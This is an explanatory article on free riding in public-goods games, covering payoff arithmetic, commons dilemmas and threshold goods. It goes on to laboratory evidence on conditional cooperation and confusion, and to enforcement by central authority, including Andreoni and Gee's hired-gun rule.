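# Free riding in public-goods games: hierarchy, mutual punishment and reciprocity as ways to sustain a shared good

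## The public-goods game and the commons dilemma

A public-goods game is a simple model of a group that pays for something its members then share. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a fixed number, and every player gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing. Each player earns most by keeping their own money, even though the group earns most when everyone pays in. Social scientists use the game, on paper and in laboratory experiments with real payments, to study problems such as irrigation works, strikes, charity and climate protection.

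The public-goods game takes its name from economics. A public good is non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop people who have not paid from using it, and non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Street lighting comes close to being both. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces this definition to Richard Musgrave in 1969, although textbooks usually credit Paul Samuelson, who supplied the mathematics in 1954. Musgrave had already described the problem with such goods in a 1939 footnote. If many people pay for a service, one of them can save money by paying less without noticeably shrinking the supply, but if they all do it, the service shrinks for everybody. One economist of the 1930s had dismissed people who behave this way as a "pathological group". They were later given the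 more neutral name of free riders. In the game, a free rider is a player who takes a share of the pool while contributing little or nothing.

### The payoff

Most experiments use a version that economists call the voluntary contribution mechanism. Everyone decides at the same moment, and each player's earnings follow from one formula:

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + m\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)$$

Here *e* is each player's starting endowment, *c* with a player's number is that player's contribution, and *n* is the number of players. The marginal per capita return (MPCR), *m*, is the amount each player, including the contributor, receives for each token in the pool. It equals the multiplier divided by *n*, because the experimenter multiplies the pool and then splits it equally among the players.

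Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, state the two conditions that make this a dilemma. The MPCR must be below 1, so that a token in the pool returns less than a token to its giver, and the multiplier must be above 1, so that the same token returns more than a token to the group. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) expresses the same conditions as a range, with the multiplier between 1 and the number of players, *n*. It explains that below 1 the pool pays out less than the players put in, so nobody should want it filled, while above *n* each giver gets back more than they gave, so self-interest is enough to fill it.

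With five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5, the MPCR is 0.3. If all five contribute everything, the pool of 100 tokens grows to 150 and each player receives 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 80 grows to 120 and each player receives 24, but the free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. If only one player contributes everything, that player ends with 6 tokens and the other four have 26 each. Fehr and Gächter's subjects played a similar game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4.

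| Full contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 26 | 110 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 120 |
| 3 | 18 | 38 | 130 |
| 4 | 24 | 44 | 140 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |

Each extra contributor raises the group's total earnings by 10 tokens, but it takes at least four contributors for each of them to earn more than they would if nobody gave. With three, each contributor earns 18 tokens, which is less than they would have had without the pool.

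### Why keeping everything is the best reply

A player who puts one token in the pool gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, so a player who contributes all 20 loses 14. This loss is the same whatever the other four do, because their tokens add the same amount to the player's earnings either way. A free rider earns 44 rather than 30 if the other four contribute everything, and 20 rather than 6 if they contribute nothing. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does best whatever the others choose. If all five players follow it, they reach the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Each then earns 20 tokens, rather than the 30 they would earn if everyone contributed everything.

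Playing several rounds does not change this, provided that everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a selfish reason to give in the final round, so giving in the round before cannot win contributions from others in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, derive this "complete free-riding" outcome for their ten-round game.

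The argument assumes that players care only about their own earnings, but many people also care about what others earn. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that laboratory subjects around the world contribute a good deal at first, though contributions then tend to fall over the rounds. In the example, a player who contributes a token loses 0.7 and gives the other four 1.2 between them. Someone who values another player's token at a little under 60 percent of their own would therefore contribute everything, which takes a lot of concern for four strangers, but not an absurd amount.

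### Fourteen and twenty

In the example, a player who stops contributing while the other four carry on gains 14 tokens, going from 30 to 44. This gain is smaller than the player's 20-token lead over each contributor, who ends up with 24.

A free rider earns 14 tokens more than they would have by contributing, and 20 more than a player who contributed. The lead is 20 because the pool pays both players the same and the free rider still has the 20 tokens. The gain is 6 tokens smaller because the free rider gives up the return on their own contribution. Each of the other four players also loses 6 tokens, 24 in total, so the group ends up 10 tokens poorer.

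A fine deters a purely selfish free rider if it exceeds 14, the amount gained by not contributing. A fine of 15 would leave our free rider with 29, less than the 30 that contributing would have brought. But 29 is still 5 more than each contributor has, and the contributors may not be satisfied. A player who resents being overtaken, or who copies whoever earned most in the last round, responds to the gap between the free rider's earnings and a contributor's, which is 20 before any fine.

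### How strong the temptation is

The higher the MPCR, the less a player gains by not contributing. In a milder example from CORE Econ, four farmers each decide whether to pay 10 dollars towards an irrigation project. Each payment raises the value of the crop on every farm by 8 dollars, so the MPCR is 0.8. If all four pay, each gains 22 dollars, while a farmer who holds back when the others pay gains 24 dollars. Holding back a 10-dollar contribution therefore gains the farmer an extra 2 dollars, compared with 14 tokens for holding back a 20-token contribution in the running example.

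In theory this should make no difference, because not paying is dominant in both cases. In practice it makes a large one. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten and found more free riding where the marginal return was lower. They found no sign that larger numbers do harm by themselves. Isaac, Walker and Williams then went up to groups of 100, and the groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than the groups of four and ten. (Most of these experiments paid students in course credit instead of cash.)

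That result runs against the common belief that big groups are worse at this, and the multiplier may help explain why. To keep the MPCR at 0.3, the multiplier has to be 1.2 in a group of four and 30 in a group of 100. A player who gives a token loses 0.7 tokens in either group, but the gift makes the small group 0.2 tokens richer overall and the large one 29 tokens richer. So the finding applies to goods that stay just as valuable to each member however many people share them. If the multiplier stays fixed, a larger group does hurt, because the MPCR falls. Adding five players to the running example while keeping the multiplier at 1.5 cuts the MPCR from 0.3 to 0.15.

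### Taking instead of giving

Forests, fisheries and pastures pose a related problem. They are common-pool resources, which means they are shared stocks that shrink as people use them. As with public goods, it is hard to keep anyone out, but selfish users cause harm by taking too much rather than by failing to contribute.

A public-goods game and a commons dilemma can nonetheless have identical incentives, as Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) showed in *Bosses and Kings* by building a matched pair. In their public-goods game, each of four players starts with 10 dollars, and the experimenters triple whatever goes into the pool. In the common-pool game, the pool starts with 120 dollars. Players keep only 1 dollar of every 3 they take out, and the four share whatever is left equally. Each player earns 30 dollars if everyone contributes everything in the first game or takes nothing in the second,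 and 10 dollars in either game if everyone is fully selfish. Cox and colleagues describe the first game as creating a surplus and the second as destroying one.

The running example converts to a commons dilemma in the same way. The pool starts with all 100 tokens, and each player can withdraw up to 20. Each withdrawn token is worth 1 to the player who takes it but reduces every player's payoff, including the taker's, by 0.3. Withdrawing all 20 is therefore dominant and gains a player 14 tokens, the same as contributing nothing in the public-goods game.

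People do not treat the two versions the same, however. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, ran both online with 704 Americans, in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6. In a single round, subjects contributed 52 percent of their tokens in the giving version but left only 39 percent in the pool in the taking version. This result may not generalise. Cox and colleagues mention a 1997 comparison by Sell and Son in which the common-pool version was more efficient.

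Both of these matched pairs leave out rivalry. Whatever stays in the pool still pays everyone equally, unlike the fish in a lake. Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) argue in *The Role of Rivalry. Public Goods versus Common-Pool Resources* that rivalry is the fundamental difference between the two problems, and that a single game cannot represent both. The usual laboratory model of a commons includes rivalry. Players put effort or money into harvesting the resource, the return on each unit falls as the total rises, and each player's share of the harvest is proportional to what they put in.

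An invented case shows what this changes. Five people fish a lake, and each day of fishing by one person brings in 30 fish minus the total number of days the five spend fishing that season. The group catches the most with 15 days in total. At three days each, every day yields 15 fish and everyone takes home 45. If four of them stick to three days, the fifth does best by fishing for nine. Each day then yields only 9 fish, so the fifth takes home 81 and the others get 27 each. If everyone tries to maximize their own catch, they settle at five days and 25 fish each.

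On the lake, the group does best when everyone fishes moderately, whereas in the public-goods game it does best when everyone contributes everything. The lake also has no dominant strategy, because fishing nine days is the best reply when the others hold back, and fishing five days is best when they all overfish. In *The Role of Rivalry*, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) used this kind of difference in an experiment with a public-goods game and a common-pool game that had the same optimum but different equilibria. The greedy fisher also gets three times as much from the lake as each of the others, while a free rider in the running example can never get more than a fifth of the pool.

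The commons dilemma has the same split between private gain and shared cost as the public-goods game. A fisher keeps every fish they catch and bears only part of the fall in everyone's catch, much as a free rider keeps 20 tokens and loses only 6 of the 30 that the pool would have paid out if they had contributed.

A commons need not be open to everyone. CORE Econ follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in distinguishing common property, where a defined community of users can keep outsiders away, from open-access resources such as ocean fisheries. Cox and colleagues complain that some scholars have used "common property" to mean open-access resources since Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons".

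### Goods that need a minimum

Some public goods, such as a bridge, are of little use unless they are complete. When a good requires a minimum total contribution, contributing can be rational even for a selfish player. Suppose that in the running example the pool pays 24 tokens to each of the five players once it holds 80, pays nothing if it falls short, and pays nothing extra for going over. If four players contribute 20 each, they earn 24 and the free rider earns 44, as before. But now a contributor who withdrew would end up with only 20, because the pool would pay nothing. The free rider still has no reason to contribute, since doing so would reduce their earnings from 44 to 24.

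Contributions of 16 from each player would also be an equilibrium, leaving each with 28 tokens. So would contributions of zero, since no one can reach 80 alone. A recycling experiment with two players and a threshold of 84 items has the same structure. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) identifies two kinds of equilibrium in it: neither player recycles anything, or their contributions add up to exactly 84, which they can split in many ways. Part of the players' difficulty is agreeing on a split. Marks, Lehr and Brastow (2003), who describe a classroom version in *Cooperation Versus Free-Riding in a Threshold Public Goods Setting*, point out that free riding is no longer a dominant strategy in such games, although players are still tempted to let others contribute. The counterpart of the MPCR in these games is the "step return", which Croson and Marks (2000)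 introduced in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* to measure what the good is worth relative to the private money it costs.

Without a threshold, a selfish player in a single round has no such reason to give, so a reason has to come from outside the basic game. It could come from an authority that can fine free riders, from members who punish each other at their own expense, or from reciprocity, where each member gives only as long as the others do, so nobody can count on earning 44 for long. Researchers disagree about which of these sustains a shared good and whether the gain is worth the cost.

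## Why contributing regardless of what others do fails

An unconditional contributor contributes no matter what the others do. Five of them would earn 30 tokens each, but a free rider who replaced one of them would earn 44, and the other four would keep contributing.

### How free riders take over

If players copy high earners, or if earnings stand for offspring, as in evolutionary biology, the type of player that earns more becomes more common.

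In any group with both contributors and free riders, each free rider earns 20 tokens more than each contributor. If everyone copies the top earner in their own group, a group of four contributors and one free rider becomes five free riders in a single step, and the original free rider's earnings drop from 44 tokens to 20.

When groups form at random, free riders spread even if players compare earnings across groups. Such comparisons can favor contributors, because a contributor among contributors earns 30 tokens and a free rider among free riders earns 20. But under random grouping, both types have the same number of contributing companions on average. Each of those companions is worth 6 tokens to a player of either type, so the free rider stays ahead by the 14 tokens that not contributing always gains. Free riders therefore spread whether they start as 1 percent of the population or 90 percent.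 *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* gives this as the standard result for a "well-mixed" population.

The way out, in theory, is for contributors to meet each other more often than chance would have it, which biologists call assortment. Let *r* measure it: with probability *r* a companion is certain to be of the player's own type, and otherwise the companion is a random member of the population. If a share *p* of the population contributes, a contributor can expect (*n* − 1)(*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*) contributing companions, and a free rider only (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is (*n* − 1)*r*, whatever *p* is. For each token given, these extra companions bring the contributor *m*(*n* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the MPCR, and giving the token costs 1 − *m*. Contributors therefore earn more on average when

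$$r > \frac{1-m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58. At exactly that level, contributors and non-contributors both average 25 tokens if half the population contributes.

This demanding condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* states as *c* < *b* × *r*. Helping spreads if its cost is less than the benefit to the recipient times the relatedness of the two. Here the cost is 0.7 and the total benefit to the other four is 1.2, so relatedness would have to exceed 0.58. Even five full siblings, with a relatedness of 0.5, would fall short. Doubling the group to ten while keeping the multiplier at 1.5 raises the threshold to 0.63. If the MPCR stays at 0.3 instead, the threshold drops to 0.26, because each contribution then gives the same amount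 to more people.

A single number is enough only because the game is linear, meaning that every token adds the same amount. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) derives a condition for the linear case and notes that other public goods require knowing the probability of every possible group composition. If a bridge needs four contributors, for example, the result depends on how often four of them are in the same group.

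Assortment seems to help human contributors too. *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success* describes evidence that cooperative people can thrive when they end up in groups together. But one obvious way to form such groups is to choose companions by their past behavior, and someone who does that no longer contributes regardless of what others do.

### What happens in the laboratory

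*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) measures how fast contributions fall, using data from 129 studies. These covered 237 games without punishment, rewards or communication, and 17,940 participants. The average contribution was 49 percent of the endowment in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. If each player has 20 tokens, the average contribution starts at about 10 and falls to about 5.5 by the tenth round, still well above the zero that pure self-interest predicts.

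In 1988 the economist James Andreoni tested whether contributions decline because players misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that keeping everything earns them more. He restarted the game by surprise, and contributions recovered, although players who had simply learned to free ride should have continued to do so. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) point out in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that learning alone does not easily explain this recovery. Andreoni later attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

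### Measuring who gives, and on what terms

If frustration is the cause, people's willingness to give must depend on what others give. This is hard to tell from ordinary play, because a player who gives little may be selfish or may just expect little from everyone else. To separate these explanations, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating what they would give if the other three averaged 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, using the entry that matched the other three's average ordinary contribution, so any entry could cost real money.

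A selfish player should enter 21 zeros, and 13 of the students did. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did. Six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Two showed no clear pattern. Only one student gave the same positive amount in every case, and that amount was one token.

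Almost nobody in the experiment contributed regardless of what others did, and larger samples show the same pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent and unconditional contribution was very rare. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a Russian study with a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types.

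### Why contributions fall even among cooperators

Contributions most likely decline because free riders lower the average and because people tend to give a little less than the others. Conditional cooperation alone doesn't explain the decline, since contributions would stay where they started if everyone exactly matched what the others had just given.

Suppose all five players in the running example give 10 tokens in the first round, and then each gives 80 percent of the previous round's average. They give 8 tokens each in the second round, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth, and each player's earnings per round fall from 25 tokens to 20.7, even though nobody in the group is a free rider. The table compares this group with groups in which one player never gives anything and the other four respond to the average contribution of the other players.

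| What the matching players do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match fully, no free rider | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Match 80 percent, no free rider | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Match fully, one free rider | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Match 80 percent, one free rider | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Either cause would be enough to produce the decline in real contributions, which is slower than in any of these declining groups. A shortfall of only 6 percent a round would lower contributions from 49 percent of the endowment to about 27 percent, the level the survey's average implies for round ten.

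Fischbacher and Gächter tried to find out which cause matters more. They had 140 students fill in the contribution table and also play ten rounds, in new groups of four each round, while stating what they expected the others to give. Based on their tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free riders and 12 percent were hump-shaped contributors, while the remaining 10 percent fitted no category. The students' expectations moved part of the way towards what the others had just contributed.

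Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds, changing some of these factors. When the simulated players updated their expectations as the students had but matched them perfectly, contributions stayed at about the initial 8 tokens, so growing pessimism wasn't causing the fall. When the players used the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Surprisingly, contributions fell almost as much when every player had the same average table, which removed the free riders as a separate type, although they levelled off in the last rounds while the students' contributions kept falling. These results suggest that free riders speed up the decline but imperfect matching is enough to cause it.

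Under the average table, a player contributed about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for every token the others gave on average, a much larger shortfall than 20 percent. Players who followed this table exactly would settle at about 1.7 tokens each, though in the repeated game the students gave more than their tables implied, especially early on.

Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, asked 123 people in groups of three how much they would contribute for each combination of the other two members' contributions. For the same average, people gave less when the other two gave unequal amounts, so they tend to give less when the others give 2 and 6 than when both give 4. One possible reason is that people dislike being worse off than someone else, which makes the lowest contribution matter more than the average suggests. A single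 free rider may then do more harm than the table above shows.

### Are they just confused?

All of this assumes that contributions show what people want, but Burton-Chellew and West think many are mistakes. On their "confused learners" hypothesis, people are unsure how to make the most money, so they start by contributing a middling amount and give less as they learn that giving costs them money.

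Players can take a while to discover this, because other people's choices obscure the effect of their own. In the running example, a player's own choice can change their earnings by 14 tokens and the other four players' choices can change them by 24, so the player controls 37 percent of the 38-token range. This share is larger in smaller groups and where the MPCR is lower, so learners should stop contributing sooner in those games. Across the 237 games, contributions did fall fastest under those conditions.

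Burton-Chellew and West also told 216 people to put coins into a "black box" that would return some number of coins, partly by chance. The box was actually a public-goods game, and the chance element came from the other players. Among people who controlled 43 percent of the range of their earnings, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent of the endowment over 16 rounds. Among those who controlled 11 or 12 percent, contributions ended at just over half of the endowment. The usual decline can therefore occur among people who don't know that anyone else is involved, where frustrated kindness could hardly be the cause.

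That shows what learning can do, but not that learning is what happens when players know about each other. The comparison across games also assumes that the mix of player types is the same at every group size and MPCR, but people who care about others might well give up sooner when each token does less good. Burton-Chellew and West tried four versions of that idea, and none fitted the data as well as learning did.

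In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people state how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other players, who were computers and could not benefit from generosity. About half still acted as conditional cooperators, contributing more when the computers contributed more. People who misunderstood the game tended to contribute more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee that they understood it.

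Several groups have responded by trying to remove the confusion. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which choices would maximize their own income and the group's, and found no significant effect on contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players extra training. These players contributed more with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed, as one would expect if people care who receives the money.

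But the training may not have worked as well as it seemed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments, 74 percent of players still answered incorrectly when asked whether the income-maximizing contribution depends on what others give, which it doesn't. They also cite an earlier study in which about 40 percent of 2,042 people got a similar question wrong after passing a quiz. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answer that researchers should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

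Neither side is probably entirely right. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* tries to separate the causes by varying how others' contributions are determined and what players know about them. It attributes at least 40 percent of average conditional cooperation to residual factors such as confusion and anchoring on the number shown, most of the rest to dislike of inequality, some to conformity and very little to reciprocity. This breakdown assumes that the influences are additive, so the exact figures call for some caution, but a large role for both confusion and social motives fits the other evidence. For instance, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, identify a quarter of their participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who match others only when doing so makes the group better off. Confused people would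 be unlikely to make that distinction.

The restart effect is also disputed. A talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, attributes it to self-interest combined with false beliefs about the payoffs. This explanation is harder to believe of people who have faced the same dilemma for years with their own money. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 7,108 such people, borrowers in Sierra Leone, typically in groups of five, for up to five years. Members of a group were jointly liable for its loan, and if they failed to repay in full, all of them lost access to further credit.

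Repayment started high and fell from month to month. When a group finished one loan and began another, the share paid on time rose by about 4 percentage points on average, although the members and rules were mostly the same, and then fell again. The decline was faster after each restart. In interviews, borrowers described fellow members as "relaxed" and "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation wears out. They argue that learning isn't the main cause, since people who had learned to free ride shouldn't need to learn it again with every loan.

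This is good evidence that cooperation can decay even when people aren't confused, but it doesn't settle what happens in the laboratory game. A loan group must reach a threshold, so a member who stopped paying could lose something valuable, and often did. The lender's staff also reminded members of their duties before each new loan, so the fresh start may have mattered less than the reminder.

### Can a steady contributor bring the others along?

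If most people respond to what others do, someone who always contributes might raise a group's contributions, just as a free rider lowers them. In *Suckers or saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) reported that people in their studies gave more when their group included a consistent contributor, who often did no worse as a result.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) planted artificial players who always gave everything or always gave nothing in online games of 24 people, each linked to a few neighbours. The real players behaved broadly like conditional cooperators, and were as likely to cut their contributions beside a free rider as to raise them beside a steady giver. The steady givers' positive influence reached only their direct neighbours.

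How much contributing regardless of what others do can raise a group's contributions depends on how closely the others match. In the running example, if one player always contributes 20 tokens and the other four match perfectly, all four eventually contribute 20 as well. If a free rider replaces one of the matchers, the remaining three only reach 10. The steady contributor then earns 15 tokens, less than the 20 guaranteed by keeping everything.

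With four players who follow Fischbacher and Gächter's average table, the steady contributor raises the others' contributions from about 1.7 tokens each to 4.5. The four players' earnings rise from 20.8 tokens each to 26.9, but the steady contributor earns only 11.4, so if people copy the most successful players, nobody will copy the steady contributor.

For a player who gives 20 tokens to break even, the other four would have to contribute about 47 more tokens between them in response, or nearly 12 each. They would need to see the contributions, match them closely and have enough rounds left to respond. Breaking even is far easier with a higher MPCR. In CORE Econ's irrigation project, a farmer who pays 10 dollars loses only 2 on balance, so a steady contributor comes out ahead if their example persuades just one other farmer to pay.

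## The case for a central authority

If others don't follow a steady contributor's example, they continue to benefit from that person's contributions without giving anything themselves. Advocates of a central authority conclude that good examples are not enough, and that a group needs someone with the power to make members worse off if they keep their tokens than if they contribute them. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds parts of this argument in Chinese works of the fourth and third centuries BC, but credits the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and David Hume with the first full statements.

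### Hobbes, Olson and Hardin

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) thinks a person will follow the rules of fair dealing if he wants to and "when he can do it safely", but this is seldom safe where nobody can punish those who break them. He does not claim that everyone is a cheat, and many of the people he describes could be conditional cooperators who have good reason to expect the worst of each other. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so promises don't help these people unless someone can enforce them.

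Hobbes considers the objection that bees and ants live together peacefully without a ruler. He answers that among bees the private good and the common good are the same, which in the public-goods game would mean an MPCR above 1. He adds that people enjoy comparing themselves with others and coming out ahead. Someone who enjoys this values the free rider's lead over the contributors as well as the money, so deterring them takes a larger fine.

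Hobbes's remedy is for each person to give up the right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. The members thereby give the ruler enough strength to frighten each of them into keeping the peace. Hobbes wants this strength in one place because people who each follow their own judgment disagree about how to use it and hinder each other. Taylor objects that Hobbes in effect considers only a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the problem, played once. Hume, by contrast, gave future benefits a large role.

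Three centuries later, the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to groups of every kind. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he challenges the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. His test case is the state, which can draw on patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and which supplies the law and order that all business depends on. Even so, he observes, no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, and all of them have to tax.

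Olson's explanation depends on group size. Suppose 1,000 people play the running example with the multiplier still at 1.5. The MPCR falls to 0.0015, and a member who keeps all 20 tokens reduces each other member's payoff by 0.03 of a token. The others wouldn't notice the loss, so they wouldn't respond. Olson calls such a group "latent" and argues that its members will contribute only if there is a "selective incentive", a penalty or reward that depends on what each member does. The incentive has to be worth more to each member than their share of the cost. An organization that cannot compel people to join can offer its members a reward that outsiders can't have.

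Olson would call five players an "intermediate" group rather than a latent one, because each full contribution is worth 6 tokens to every other member, which they would certainly notice. Such a group may or may not provide the good, but it needs some coordination to do so. His case for coercion is therefore much stronger for nations than for the small groups in most experiments. The laboratory groups of 100 that contributed generously do not refute him, because their MPCR did not shrink with size.

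In his 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He distrusted appeals to conscience because people who ignore them benefit from the restraint of those who respond. Unconditional contributors die out in evolutionary models for much the same reason. Hardin preferred taxes, parking meters and traffic fines, which most people accept, even if they dislike them, because they bind everyone else too.

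Selfish people can have reason to vote to be coerced. Suppose the five players vote on a rule that forces everyone to contribute all 20 tokens. A player whose vote decides the matter gets 30 tokens if the rule passes and 20 if it fails, so even someone who would never contribute voluntarily should vote yes. Hardin's word "majority" matters because if the rule needed all five votes, any one player could refuse and demand payment for agreeing. That payment could be large, since the other four stand to gain 40 tokens between them. Olson makes the same point about pledges that take effect only if everybody signs.

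### How large a fine, how many inspections

A coercive rule has to make cheating unprofitable. If the authority detects a withheld token with probability *q* and then imposes a fine of *f*, a selfish player who is indifferent to risk will contribute when the expected fine is at least what the player gains by keeping the token:

$$q \times f \ge 1 - m$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.7 per token, or 14 for all 20. If the authority checks each player one time in four, the fine has to be 56 tokens, but a free rider among four full contributors ends the round with only 44. An authority that can take only the current round's earnings must therefore inspect more often. The table gives the lowest inspection rate that deters a player from keeping everything, if the authority confiscates all of a free rider's earnings from that round.

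| Other players who contribute everything | Free rider's earnings before the fine | Lowest inspection rate that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 70% |
| 1 | 26 | 54% |
| 2 | 32 | 44% |
| 3 | 38 | 37% |
| 4 | 44 | 32% |

The gain from free riding is 14 tokens in every row, but free riders have less to lose when the pool is nearly empty. A new authority facing a group of free riders therefore has to inspect them more than twice as often as an authority whose group already cooperates. If cooperation falls sharply, an inspection rate that used to be sufficient may no longer be.

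Rare inspections also deter small cheats better than large ones, because a fine can't exceed what the player has. Suppose the authority checks one player in four and charges 3 tokens for each token withheld, while the other four players contribute everything. A player who keeps 10 tokens gains 7 but faces an expected fine of 7.5. A player who keeps all 20 gains 14 and owes 60 if caught, but has only 44 to lose. The expected fine is therefore 11, and keeping everything is the most profitable way to cheat. Real authorities get around this limit by seizing savings, expelling people or locking them up, and many people dislike risk enough to be deterred by less.

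Inspectors also cost money. The group earns 50 tokens a round more with full contribution than with none, so it should spend no more than that on enforcement. An inspection rate of 32 percent means 1.6 inspections a round, so each would have to cost less than about 31 tokens. A group that would have contributed half its tokens without enforcement gains only 25 from perfect enforcement, so its spending limit is lower.

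### A fund for punishment

In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for enforcement voluntarily. Japanese participants in groups of four chose how much to give to the common good, then how much to put in a separate fund that punished whoever had given least. *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) reports that the fund raised contributions to the good, but raised earnings after the cost of punishment only under some of the cost schemes. It also notes that the penalty did not depend on how far the lowest contributor had fallen short.

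Yamagishi had measured how much the participants trusted others. Those with little trust gave less than the others to the common good when there was no fund, but more to the fund when there was one. His explanation is that they wanted cooperation but didn't believe it would happen on its own. Such a person has more reason to pay for a change in the rules than to set an example.

Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more without sanctions. On his theory they should also have differed in what they paid towards the sanctioning system, but they did not. Trust seems to explain who pays within a group better than it explains differences between countries. (Everyone would still prefer that somebody else filled the fund, a difficulty that evolutionary models of such funds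 try to solve.)

### The hired gun

Andreoni and Gee designed an enforcer that needs to punish only one person. They named it after the hero of a 1950s television western, a gun for hire who brings order to places full of private feuds. It works as follows in the running example, with one token as the smallest unit:

1. All five players choose their contributions, knowing the rule.
2. The enforcer finds the lowest contribution and the next lowest.
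3. The lowest contributor pays the difference between the two, plus 1 token. Players who tie for lowest all pay.
4. If all five give the same amount but less than 20, each pays 1 token. If all give 20, nobody pays.

Suppose three players give 20 tokens, one gives 12 and one gives 5. The player who gave 5 is fined 7 + 1 = 8 tokens and ends up 1 token behind the player who gave 12. Giving 13 instead would have cost a net 5.6 tokens and avoided the fine. The player who gave 12 would then be the lowest contributor, and would do better by giving 14. Each player wants to give just more than the lowest contributor, so contributions stop rising only when everyone gives 20. Andreoni and Gee give the general version and proofs in an appendix.

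A lone free rider who keeps all 20 tokens is fined 21 and ends with 23, while the contributors have 24. So the rule removes both the gain from free riding and the free rider's lead over the contributors, whereas a fine of 15 would not remove both. If the two lowest contributions are close, as they should be once players understand the rule, the fines are tiny. Andreoni and Gee compare the rule to speed enforcement, where the police tend to stop the fastest car, so a driver only needs to be the second fastest.

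The enforcer needs to know the exact contributions of only two people, but it must reliably catch the right person. If the hired gun missed the lone free rider half the time, the expected fine would be 10.5 tokens, less than the 14 gained by free riding. It would have to catch the free rider two times in three for the expected fine to match the gain. Small fines suit groups where the worst offender, such as the loudest neighbor in a building, is easy to spot.

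Andreoni and Gee tested the rule on 192 people in groups of four that were reshuffled every round. Each player had 5 tokens. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it and paid $2 to every group member if given, a marginal per capita return of 0.67. In the first ten rounds, without punishment, players gave an average of 1.56 tokens. Once the experimenters introduced the hired gun, average contributions rose to 4.57 tokens and average earnings rose from $23.82 to $37.28 a round.

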